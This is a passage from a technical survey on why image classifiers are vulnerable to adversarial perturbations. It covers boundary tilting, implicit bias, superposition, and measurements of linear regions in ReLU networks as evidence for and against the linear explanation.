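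They measured tilt in trained classifiers as the angle between w and the line joining the average images of the two classes. On the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4 degrees for an SVM with strong regularisation, which favours small weights, and about 83 degrees for one with very weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. The weakly regularised weights looked like random noise, and the perturbations that fooled the classifier were hard to see, much like those that fool deep networks. In an extreme case, they first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction. The SVM then had a test error of 1.5%, yet changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could flip its decisions. Rounding errors caused this, but it shows that high accuracy on clean data does little to limit the tilt.

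Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. They had no experiment on a deep network to support this, and they noted that penalising large weights helped only when the classifier worked directly on pixels.

Boundary tilting contradicts the claim that linear behaviour in high dimension is enough to cause adversarial examples. It is consistent with the algebra, since all of these SVMs are linear. A tilted boundary has large weights in directions where the data hardly vary, which is equivalent to saying that a is small. The tilting account gives a reason for a to be small, which the 2014 argument lacks.

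### Weights that training never changes

Overfitting is not the only way to get a tilted boundary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that ordinary training leaves one behind when the data fill only part of the input space. Their network has h ReLU neurons and no biases,

N(x) = u₁ ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + u_h ReLU(w_h · x),

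and the sign of N(x) decides between two classes. The weights wᵢ start as random numbers with variance 1/n, and the output weights uᵢ stay fixed at plus or minus 1/√h. All the training inputs lie in a flat subspace that has ℓ fewer dimensions than the input space.

At each training step, the change to wᵢ is a multiple of the training inputs added together, so wᵢ can move only within their subspace. The part of wᵢ that points out of the subspace keeps its random starting value to the end. It has no effect on clean inputs, which have no component in that direction, but an attacker is free to leave the subspace. If a share r of the neurons is on at a clean input, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

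√( r · ℓ / 2n ).

With half the neurons active and 90% of the dimensions missing from the data, that is about 0.47. An input whose coordinates are of size about 1 has length about √n, while the network's output at the training points closest to the boundary grows only as a power of log n. So in high dimension, a perturbation much shorter than the input should be enough to flip the class.

A steep gradient at one point does not prove this, because ReLUs may switch as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a specific direction out of the leftover weights, adding those of the neurons with negative output weights and subtracting those of the neurons with positive ones. For an input in the positive class, a step in this direction raises the inputs of all the negative neurons and of none of the positive ones. The step needed to flip the class has length at most

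8√2 · |N(x)| · √(n/ℓ) / r′,

where r′ is the share of neurons that are on and push against the current class. One direction, with its sign reversed for the other class, works for every input in the subspace.

The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(h − 1) log(h²n). For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, this limits the network to fewer than ten neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to their proof technique. In their experiments, they trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Starting the first layer with smaller weights moved the decision boundary farther from the data in directions outside the subspace, but had almost no effect within it.

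The theory predicts the same thing. If the starting weights are smaller by a factor of about √(2n), the leftover gradient is at most 1/√n, and a successful perturbation must be about as long as the input. Weight decay has a similar effect because it shrinks the leftover weights a little at every step.

Real images satisfy the assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the other directions still have some variance, so training weakly affects the weights there. Images enlarged by copying pixels satisfy the assumption exactly. At 256 pixels a side, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' images lie in a 3,072-dimensional subspace of a 196,608-dimensional space. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, but leftover random weights may well explain why their convolutional networks kept the √n growth after training. Simon-Gabriel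 and colleagues suspected that, away from the training points, networks fall back on the gradients of their random starting weights.

This account depends on the linear explanation, because the perturbation works by making many small weights left over from initialization add up, which is the mechanism described in 2014. But it traces the vulnerability to those starting weights, and the remedy is to make them smaller.

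### Why gradient descent settles on fragile networks

Many different weight settings classify a training set perfectly, and gradient descent ends up at some of them more readily than at others. This tendency is its implicit bias. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, described it for a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, under the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, the weights θ turn towards a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for this problem:

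minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

Here yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can favour non-robust solutions for two-layer ReLU networks. Linear classifiers might suggest otherwise, because the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints also put their boundary as far as possible from the data.

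They illustrate this with n training points in n dimensions. Point i has √n in coordinate i and 0 in the others. Half the points have label yᵢ = +1 and half have yᵢ = −1. Both networks below have one neuron per training point, with output weight equal to that point's label, and both output exactly yᵢ at point i.

| | Network with a threshold | Network without a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron j | 2xⱼ/n | xⱼ/n |
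| Bias of neuron j | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 2n + 4 | n + 1 |
| l2 change that flips a training point | at least √n/2 | at most 2√2 |

In the network with a threshold, a training point gives its own neuron an input of 1 and every other neuron an input of −1. A change shorter than √n/2 cannot turn the point's own neuron off or any other neuron on.

In the network without a threshold, all the other neurons receive exactly 0, so an arbitrarily small change in the right direction activates them. Take a point with label +1 and add 4/√n to each of the n/2 coordinates that belong to the negative class. Each of the n/2 negative neurons then outputs 4/n. Together they subtract 2, so the network's output falls from 1 to −1. The length of this change is 2√2, or about 2.8, however large n is. For n = 3,072, the network with a threshold withstands any change shorter than 27.7. The implicit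 bias favours small parameters, so it favours the network without a threshold over the one with it.

The general theorem covers M training points of length √n, with at least a fraction c of them in each class. The points must be nearly orthogonal to each other and few in number:

M ≤ (n + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest absolute dot product between two different points. Every network that satisfies the optimality conditions is then vulnerable to a perturbation in the direction of the sum of all yᵢxᵢ, whose length is at most a constant times √(n/(c²M)). Vardi and colleagues prove this in three steps:

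1. They show that every training point has an output of exactly +1 or −1.
2. They show that moving a positive point against the sum does not increase the contribution of any positive neuron.
3. They show that the same move first brings all the negative neurons to the point of switching on, and then lowers the output by at least 2.

If M is proportional to n and the dot products stay bounded, the perturbation has a constant length. For random points on a sphere, where M can be at most about √n/log n, its length is roughly n^(1/4). In both cases some network of the same type withstands changes of order √n. The vulnerable direction depends only on the training set, not on the number of neurons or the starting weights. The same perturbation therefore fools every such network, which may be another reason adversarial examples transfer.

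In experiments with random points and random labels, the perturbation stayed well below √n even with n^1.5 training points, far more than the theorem covers. Changing the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the theorem applies only to training points, and random labels contain no pattern that could generalise to new ones.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new data. Their data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, and each cluster has one label. If the training set has at least k · ln²(n) points, which for n = 3,072 is an average of about 64 per cluster, networks that satisfy the optimality conditions classify new points correctly with high probability. However many neurons these networks have, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(n/(c²k)) changes the predicted label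 of almost all of those new points. Another two-layer ReLU network classifies the same data correctly and withstands perturbations of length √n/8.

Frei and colleagues' intuition for the proof is that the trained ReLU network, though nonlinear, remains sensitive to the directions of all k clusters, much as a linear classifier is. In the robust network, one neuron is on at each input, so the output responds to only one cluster's direction. A linear classifier for the same data adds up all k directions, so its gradient is about √k times as long as the robust network's, and a perturbation of about √(n/k) flips its output. The theorems therefore don't contradict the linear explanation, but give a reason why training might produce networks that are too linear in this sense, even though the same architecture can represent a robust one.

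They don't show that trained networks have a nearly constant gradient around each input. In the example without a threshold, the small contributions add up when the point is pushed in one direction, but pushing it the opposite way leaves the negative neurons off and the output unchanged. The accumulation that Goodfellow and colleagues described therefore does not depend on local linearity in every direction.

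Gradient descent can also be too slow in cases where its bias does favour robustness. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed about the smallest case there is, a network with one input and two ReLUs,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂),

and two training points, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, at a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient flow converges to it and so does ordinary gradient descent, but the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

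The boundary converges slowly because its position late in training is (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and the denominator grows only as fast as ln(t). Halving the gap to the best boundary therefore means roughly squaring the number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues calculated that the numerator settles at 1 or more in about 10% of successful runs from standard starting weights. Getting within 0.01 of the best boundary then takes a denominator of about 100, which means roughly e¹⁰⁰ steps. When the biases start at zero, the boundary begins in the best position, but training pushes it away and then brings it back very slowly.

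High dimension plays no part here, because there is only one input. The result doesn't count for or against the linear explanation, but it undermines the hope that longer training alone will fix robustness. Smorodinsky and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if a polynomial version of the ReLU replaces the ordinary one. This supports the 2014 conjecture that units that are more nonlinear would resist attack, at least in this idealised setting.

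### Non-robust features and superposition

Ilyas and co-authors argued in 2019 that adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data, which they called non-robust features. These patterns help to predict the label, but tiny changes to the image can alter them. In their best-known experiment, they perturbed images towards a wrong class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new network on the result. Almost all the labels looked wrong to people. Yet the new network classified ordinary images correctly much more often than chance, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes.

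Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* that perturbations can carry class information for a simpler reason. The one-step perturbation is the network's gradient multiplied by a factor whose sign depends on the true label. In a two-layer network with random weights, the gradients at different inputs all have a positive dot product with one common vector, so that vector alone separates the perturbations by label, even though the network is untrained. The same holds for very wide networks whose weights barely move in training. After more realistic training, the separation was no longer perfect, but a linear classifier still classified the perturbations much better than the original images.

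This doesn't fully explain the relabelling experiment, where the new network also succeeded on clean images. But it does mean that predictive perturbations alone are weak evidence for non-robust features. The feature account neither supports nor contradicts the linear explanation, because it concerns which patterns in the data a classifier can use, and a linear or a strongly curved network could rely on them equally well.

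In research into the inner workings of networks, superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that attackers exploit the overlaps between these directions. Activating feature i by a small δᵢ also moves a target feature by δᵢ times their overlap. With 80 overlapping features, overlaps of 0.1 and activations of 0.1, each feature moves the target by 0.01, and together they move it by 0.8. Networks can learn negative biases that cancel ordinary amounts of interference, much like the threshold in the robust network of Vardi and colleagues, but a coordinated attack can produce more interference than the biases cancel.

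Gorton and Lewis tested this in small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how rarely each feature occurs. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from one dip where features shared a dimension in pairs of opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the overlaps between features were about twice as large on average in models trained without it.

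Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for a real network. They took versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that had undergone adversarial training at different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders on each. Sparse autoencoders try to reconstruct a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in ResNet18, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes only from the small models.

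The superposition account relies on the linear explanation, or at least on its arithmetic. The interference is a sum of many small terms that an attacker can align, as in w · η, but the terms come from hidden features instead of pixels. The number of features that overlap inside the network then matters in place of the number of pixels in the image.

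## How large the linear regions around data points are

An attacker who knows only the gradients at the original image can predict exactly how a perturbation changes the logits, as long as the perturbed image stays in the same linear region. The prediction may be inexact if a perturbation within a usual budget moves the image out of that region.

### Distance to the edge

In the two-neuron example, the edge of the linear region was the nearest line on which a neuron switches. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the same rule for a network of any size, where z is the number that enters a neuron's ReLU:

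distance to edge = min over all neurons of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖.

The formula treats the switching surface of a neuron in a deeper layer as flat, which is correct only inside the region, because the real surface bends wherever an earlier neuron switches. The minimum distance over all neurons is still exact, since no other neuron switches on the way to the nearest surface.

The l∞ distance to the edge of the linear region is never larger than the l2 distance. If the slopes are normally distributed, the l∞ distance is about 22 times smaller for an MNIST image and about 44 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image.

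Some studies use a simpler version. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides a neuron's pre-activation by the length of the neuron's own weight vector. The result is a distance in the space of the layer's inputs, which equals the distance in pixel space only for the first layer.

### Why more neurons bring the edge closer

Each neuron adds another edge that could be the nearest one, so larger networks should have nearer edges. Hanin and Rolnick worked out how much nearer for randomly initialized networks. Along a straight line of inputs, a neuron's input z changes at a moderate rate and doesn't oscillate much, so it crosses zero only a few times. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of edges, and the average number of regions on a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons.

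Specially chosen weights can give a ReLU network exponentially many linear regions, but these counts are fragile. One construction computes a sawtooth function with 2ᵏ teeth using only 3k + 4 neurons. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise to its weights and biases, most of the sawtooth structure disappeared.

In many dimensions the edges form a surface, and its average area per unit of volume is again proportional to the number of neurons, N. If this area is cN, the points within a distance t of the surface fill at most a fraction of about 2t · cN of the volume, so at least half of all points are farther than 1/(4cN) from any edge. The average distance to the nearest edge is therefore at least a constant divided by N.

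This is only a lower bound, and it holds only before training. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95–98% and measured the distance to the nearest region boundary from 10,000 random points with the same pixel means and variances as the digits. The distance grew and then shrank during training, but stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. Real training and test images gave similar results.

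For one of their networks, which had 64 neurons in four layers of 16, the rule puts the nearest edge of the linear region at an l2 distance of 0.006 to 0.023. If the rule also held for a network with 3,072 neurons, the edge would be 0.0001 to 0.0005 away. For comparison, the smallest possible change to one pixel in an 8-bit image is 0.0039 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### Splitting a line into affine pieces

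An attacker has no particular reason to head for the nearest edge, so it is also useful to know how many regions lie along the path of an attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a method for this, ExactLine, which finds every edge on the straight line between two inputs. It works through the network one layer at a time. Along the line, coordinate i of the first ReLU layer's input moves steadily from a starting value qᵢ to a final value rᵢ. It reaches zero after a fraction

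αᵢ = −qᵢ / (rᵢ − qᵢ)

of the way, if that fraction is between 0 and 1. Sorting these fractions splits the line into pieces, and on each piece the layer's output is again a straight line. The method then repeats the calculation for every piece in the next layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a toy network that scores loan applicants by age and income. Between an applicant aged 20 with an income of $30,000 and one aged 30 with $50,000, the first neuron's input rises from −1 to 2 and the second's falls from 4 to −2. The neurons switch one third and two thirds of the way along this line, which divides it into three pieces on which the network is linear. With several layers of d neurons, the number of pieces could grow as d raised to the number of layers. In practice most neurons never switch along the line, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with over 60,000 neurons.

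They also counted the linear pieces along the straight line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test image, to calculate exactly how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. They found an average of about 2,580, 3,580 and 14,060 pieces for three convolutional networks of increasing size. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 30, so the average piece was between 0.002 and 0.012 long, depending on the network. An FGSM step of 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74, about 6% of the distance from black to the image. If the pieces are equally dense everywhere, such a step crosses roughly 150 regions in the smallest network and 800 in the largest.

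Their test of the linear explanation used lines from an image to an FGSM version that the network classified differently. If both images lay in the same region, the line would have a single piece. Instead it had many. They then compared the number of pieces per unit of length with that for random perturbations of the same size. On MNIST, the ratios were:

| Training | Median ratio, FGSM to random | Middle half of the ratios |
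|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99–1.76 |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.22 | 0.97–1.51 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92–1.38 |

DiffAI trains a network on guaranteed bounds for its output over all allowed perturbations. In ordinary networks, lines in the FGSM direction crossed more regions than lines in a random direction about three quarters of the time. This is probably because an FGSM step changes the neurons' inputs faster than random noise does, so more of those inputs reach zero.

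Sotoudeh and Thakur say these results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation. They also tested the weaker requirement that the gradient stay roughly constant. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each later piece, weighting each difference by the length of the piece. The average difference was over 250%.

This is a large number. If it means the length of the difference relative to the length of the starting gradient, the later gradients must have been at least 1.5 times as long as the starting one on average, because two gradients of equal length differ by at most 200%, when they point in opposite directions. These were also lines on which a single gradient step had succeeded, where one might expect the linear approximation to be most accurate.

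The 250% figure is good evidence that the gradient changed a lot in the networks Sotoudeh and Thakur tested, but it is hard to compare with other measurements. It is an average of ratios, which a few images with a very small starting gradient can make large, and they give no median for this measure. They also don't name the networks in this experiment or state ε, though one figure labels the adversarial image "FGSM + 3%", which is close to 8/255 if it refers to the pixel range.

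Networks trained to be robust, especially with DiffAI, had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both.

### Narrow regions that reach far

A linear region can be thin in one direction and very long in another, so the small distances to the nearest edge do not show that the regions are tiny. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far regions extend in both their narrow and long directions. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and pixel values from −1 to 1. Each region is the set of inputs that satisfy 3,072 inequalities from the neurons and 1,568 from the limits on pixel values.

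The radius of the largest ball that fits inside a linear region measures how narrow the region is, and it can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem. An image's distance to the edge of its region can't exceed this radius. By this measure, regions on the decision boundary between two digits were usually narrower than regions around test images.

To measure how far a region reaches, they searched it for the point that the network assigns most confidently to each of the ten digits. The distance from the test image to the farthest of these ten points is a lower bound on the region's length. The search also shows how many classes the region contains. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained with batch normalisation or dropout. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's input using its mean and spread over a batch of images, and dropout turns off random neurons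 during training.

| Network | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Average classes in the region | Average distance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 97.8% | 1.1 | 26.4 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.001 | 97.9% | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 97.5% | 1.0 | 25.3 |
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 8.8 | 23.8 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 1.0 | 25.4 |

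Opposite corners of the input space are 56 apart on this scale, so a typical region in the ordinary networks spanned nearly half that distance. With the lower learning rate, the region around an average test image included points that the network assigned to almost nine of the ten digits. Zhang and Wu point out that this contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's suggestion that two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different labels. The two sets of measurements are compatible in high dimension because an image with thousands of surfaces around it is almost certain to be very close to one of them, while the nearest surface in some other direction may be far away.

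Accuracy gives little information about the regions. The two ordinary networks in the table differ by 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, but one has about eight times as many classes per region as the other. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, with distances of 21 to 27 and an average of 3 to 10 classes per region, although these small networks were only about 70% accurate.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) counted the neighbours of each region in networks trained on house prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Regions containing training points tended to have more neighbours than the theoretical upper limit on the average across all regions. The paper suggests that a classifier may concentrate its edges between the classes, which would leave many data points in outer regions that extend to infinity. This would fit the long regions Zhang and Wu found.

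### Regions near the data during training

The distance from a data point to the edge of its region and the number of regions nearby both change as a network trains. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) calculates an upper limit on the number of regions in a ball around a data point. It first bounds how much each neuron's input can change within the ball. A neuron can't switch on or off there if its input at the centre is larger, in absolute value, than that bound. If C neurons might switch, the ball contains at most 2ᶜ regions.

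They applied this to small networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in images reduced to 6 by 6 pixels, with balls of radius 0.4. During training, the edges of the regions tended to move away from the training images, and more and more of the balls lay entirely within one region. The upper limit on the number of regions nevertheless tended to be higher for balls around training images than for balls around arbitrary points, though this may only mean that the bound is looser there. The radius may also be very small, because some of their random test images had pixel values from 0 to 255, and on that scale 0.4 is less than half a grey level.

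Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed larger networks through much longer training. They chose 25 random perpendicular directions around a data point and stepped a distance r both ways along each, usually with r = 0.005. They passed the resulting 50 points through the network and counted the neurons in each layer that switch among them, meaning those whose input is positive at some points and negative at others. The total across layers is their estimate of local complexity. Deeper layers distort the neighbourhood, so the estimate becomes less reliable for r above about 0.014.

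In most of the networks Humayun and colleagues trained, local complexity went through three phases. It fell at the start of training, rose until the network fitted the training set, and then fell again long afterwards. In the last phase, the edges of the linear regions moved away from the data and gathered around the decision boundary. For one MNIST network, they counted the regions in four two-dimensional windows of equal area late in training. The two windows at the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018.

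Humayun and colleagues also found that accuracy under PGD rose during the last phase, although they trained only on clean images. They call this delayed robustness. In a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images with a batch size of 200, it began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the data. Hanin and Rolnick trained for 20 passes, which is probably why they saw only a slight change in the distances. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to gain robustness after 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate under PGD as on clean images.

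This is surprising, since Guo and colleagues' iterated attack fooled an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on 99.96% of images at a budget of 0.03. Gradient masking could explain part of it, because very long training tends to make a network extremely confident, and the gradient of the loss may then become too small for PGD to use. But Humayun and colleagues checked one case with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients, and robustness rose there too.

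The PGD attack was also weak at the largest budgets. On CIFAR-10 it took 10 steps of 0.0156, so it could move an input by at most 0.156, less than the largest budget of 0.20. The results are good evidence that the edges move late in training, but weaker evidence of how robust the networks become.

Another limit is that local complexity is measured at a small scale. An FGSM step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image is about 350 times as long as the r = 0.005 used in the measurement, so even if local complexity falls to a low value, the linear region around an image may be far smaller than the box of allowed perturbations.

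Batch normalisation largely removes the effect. Humayun and colleagues explain that it centres each neuron's input on the average image, which moves the neuron's switching surface as close to the training data as possible. This agrees with Zhang and Wu, whose networks with batch normalisation had the narrowest regions. CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation showed little or no delayed robustness, and the local complexity of a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet data kept rising. Most high-performing convolutional networks use batch normalisation, so the late fall in local complexity may be uncommon.

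### Local complexity and the slope of the network

Patel and Montúfar calculate local complexity differently. To avoid counting the edges of one exact network, they add a little random noise to every bias and take the average density of edges at each data point. Let zᵢ(x) be the input of neuron i before the bias, so that the neuron switches where zᵢ(x) equals the bias. For neurons that influence the output, they derive

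local complexity ≈ sum over neurons i of the average of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)),

where ρᵢ is the bell curve of the noisy bias. A neuron adds the most when its input is close to its bias and changes steeply, and these are the same conditions that make |z| / ‖∇z‖ small.

Their bound on total variation, which is the average length of the network's gradient over the data, follows in three steps:

1. The network's gradient at x is at most C times the sum of the gradient lengths of all neurons in any one layer, where C limits how steep the later layers are.
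2. Adding this up over all L layers shows that L times the total variation is at most the largest C times the sum of the average gradient lengths of all neurons.
3. Local complexity is at least a constant times that same sum, minus a correction that is usually small.

If local complexity is low, the neurons have small gradients, so the network's gradient must also be small unless the later layers have large gradients.

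On 1,000 MNIST images, a network with four layers of 200 neurons and unusually large starting weights became more robust late in training as its local complexity and total variation fell together, as the theory suggests. But C also changes during training, and Patel and Montúfar found a more complicated relationship between local complexity and total variation in other settings. Their proof that low total variation rules out adversarial examples covers only networks with a single input. With thousands of inputs, a gradient that is small at the data points may be large a short distance away.

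They also derive, under some assumptions, that stronger weight decay lowers the limit on local complexity late in training, and their experiments usually agreed. Humayun and colleagues found that strong weight decay lowered the mid-training peak in local complexity but could also delay or remove the late fall. Both results make sense if weight decay stops many of the edges from gathering near the data.

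The number of linear regions also depends on the training objective. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared ordinary classifiers with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar outputs to altered copies of the same image. They used the same main network for all methods and counted the regions exactly in a two-dimensional slice through three training images. After 100 epochs on MNIST, the classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy, while SimCLR, a self-supervised method that also pushes different images apart, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy, and SimCLR had 8,080 regions and 75.7% accuracy.

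The main network was the same, so the number of neurons does not determine the number of regions near the data after training. Muthivhi and van Zyl did not attack their networks, so it is unknown whether the ones with fewer regions were more robust. The classifiers' region counts rose overall, but the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether a slight decline came before or after the rapid rise.

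*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) treats as established that training moves the boundaries of the linear regions, and adds a separate measurement for each class. None of this work suggests that ordinary training enlarges the regions enough to contain every perturbation within the budget.

### Small regions and approximate linearity

An l∞ box of half-width ε contains every perturbation of l2 length up to ε, so a network can be exactly linear over the box only if the nearest edge of the linear region is at an l2 distance of at least ε. For the network with 64 neurons, that distance was about 0.02 or less, while a common MNIST budget is 0.3. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a step of 8/255 probably crosses hundreds of regions, and even a fivefold reduction from robust training would leave dozens. Linear regions are therefore much too small for networks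 to be exactly linear at the usual budgets, except perhaps in networks trained specifically to have large regions.

A network can still be approximately linear along a path that crosses many region boundaries if the gradient changes little across them. If a path crosses 800 boundaries and each changes the slope by 0.01% of its starting value, the total change is at most 8%.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested how well the density of regions tracks nonlinearity in trained networks. Their measure of nonlinearity, absolute deviation, is the area between the network's output along a line and the straight line that joins its end values. It depends on both the size of each region and the change in slope between regions. They calculated it for the convolutional networks VGG8 and ResNet18 along 1,024 closed paths. Each path joined eight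 copies of a training image, shifted around a circle with a radius of four pixels.

Density and deviation were almost unrelated. Across all training settings, their rank correlation lay between −0.15 and 0.27, where 1 means they order the paths identically. In one comparison, Gamba and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function. Deviation rose on essentially every path in both networks, but density rose on 95% of the paths in ResNet18 and on none in VGG8.

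They also trained ResNet18s of increasing width with 20% random labels. Density rose steadily with width. Deviation peaked at the width where the network could just fit every training label, then fell, as did test error. The widest networks had the most regions but were less nonlinear than some narrower ones, so the affine functions on their neighbouring regions must have been more similar.

Shifting an image by a few pixels changes it far more than a typical attack does, and in different directions, so Gamba and colleagues' results don't show that networks are nearly linear within a perturbation budget. They do show that counting regions can't determine whether networks are nearly linear there. Sotoudeh and Thakur's 250% figure is stronger evidence against approximate linearity than any of their counts, because it compares gradients directly.

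## Whether networks are nearly linear at the distance of an attack

The gradient can stay nearly constant along a path that crosses hundreds of region edges, so the linear explanation depends on how much the gradient changes over the distance of an attack. In networks with random weights, it provably changes very little. For trained networks there are only measurements, and the results depend heavily on the kind of training.

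### Three scales around an input

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three scales around an input. Its inputs all have length √n, where n is the number of coordinates, so a typical coordinate has size 1.

- Microscopic steps are much shorter than 1. The very shortest stay inside one linear region, where the gradient is constant. Slightly longer ones cross an edge, where the gradient of a ReLU network jumps.
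- Mesoscopic steps are longer but still much shorter than √n. The nearest adversarial examples lie at this scale, at a distance of about 1.
- Macroscopic steps are comparable to √n, the length of the input itself. The function may be very complicated at this scale.

These scales are defined by limits as n grows, so no single number separates them. For n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, an input of length √n has length 55.4, and a step of length 1 is 1.8% of that. An FGSM step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image is about 6% of the image's length, or 3.2 when the image is rescaled to length √n, so the usual budget is roughly mesoscopic.

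### Why one gradient step fools a random network

Bubeck and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of h neurons,

f(x) = (1/√h) · [ a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + … + a_h ψ(w_h · x) ],

where ψ is the activation function and the sign of f decides the class. The coordinates of each wⱼ are independent normal numbers with variance 1/n, which gives wⱼ a length of about 1. Each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Three estimates describe the network around an input of length √n:

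1. The output is of order 1. Each wⱼ · x is a normal number with variance 1, and the random signs make the sum of h terms grow only as √h, which the factor in front cancels. For ReLUs the typical size is 0.71.
2. The length of the gradient is of order 1 for the same reason. For ReLUs it is also about 0.71, because half the neurons are on.
3. If ψ is smooth, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives, has a norm of about 1/√n. Along any one direction u the curvature is only about 1/n, because each neuron contributes a term proportional to (wⱼ · u)². Taking the worst of all directions in n dimensions raises this by a factor of about √n.

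Ignoring logarithms, the gradient therefore changes by at most about R/√n over a step of length R. For R = 1 and n = 3,072, that is 1.8%.

A short lemma shows how this makes an attack possible. Suppose the gradient changes by at most a fraction q of its length during a step along the gradient, and the linear formula predicts that the output f will change by η. Then the actual change is within q|η| of η. For example, if f is 0.5, the attacker aims for η = −1, and q is 10%, the new output is between −0.6 and −0.4, so the class flips. If the gradient has length 0.71, the step has length 1.4, which is 2.5% of the input's length.

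For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues prove that one gradient step flips the sign with high probability if the number of neurons is subexponential in n. They regard this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis.

ReLU networks require a different proof, because their Hessian is zero inside a region and undefined on the edges. Bubeck and colleagues instead bound the change in the gradient by counting the neurons that switch:

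1. On a step of length R, a given neuron switches with a probability of at most about R√(2 log n / n).
2. The neurons that switch have random signs aⱼ, so their effects on the gradient mostly cancel. This makes the change small for any one endpoint.
3. To cover all endpoints at once, they place a very fine grid over the ball of allowed steps. Between any point and the nearest grid point, at most 4n neurons switch.
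4. Any 4n neurons together contribute at most about √(n/h) to the gradient, up to logarithms. This is small only if h is much larger than n.

The proof therefore requires h to be at least a constant times n log² n and below about exp(n^0.24). The upper limit exists because a wider network needs a finer grid. These conditions make sense only for very large n. If all the unstated constants were 1, a network with 3,072 input coordinates would need at least 198,000 neurons but also fewer than 1,000, so no network would qualify.

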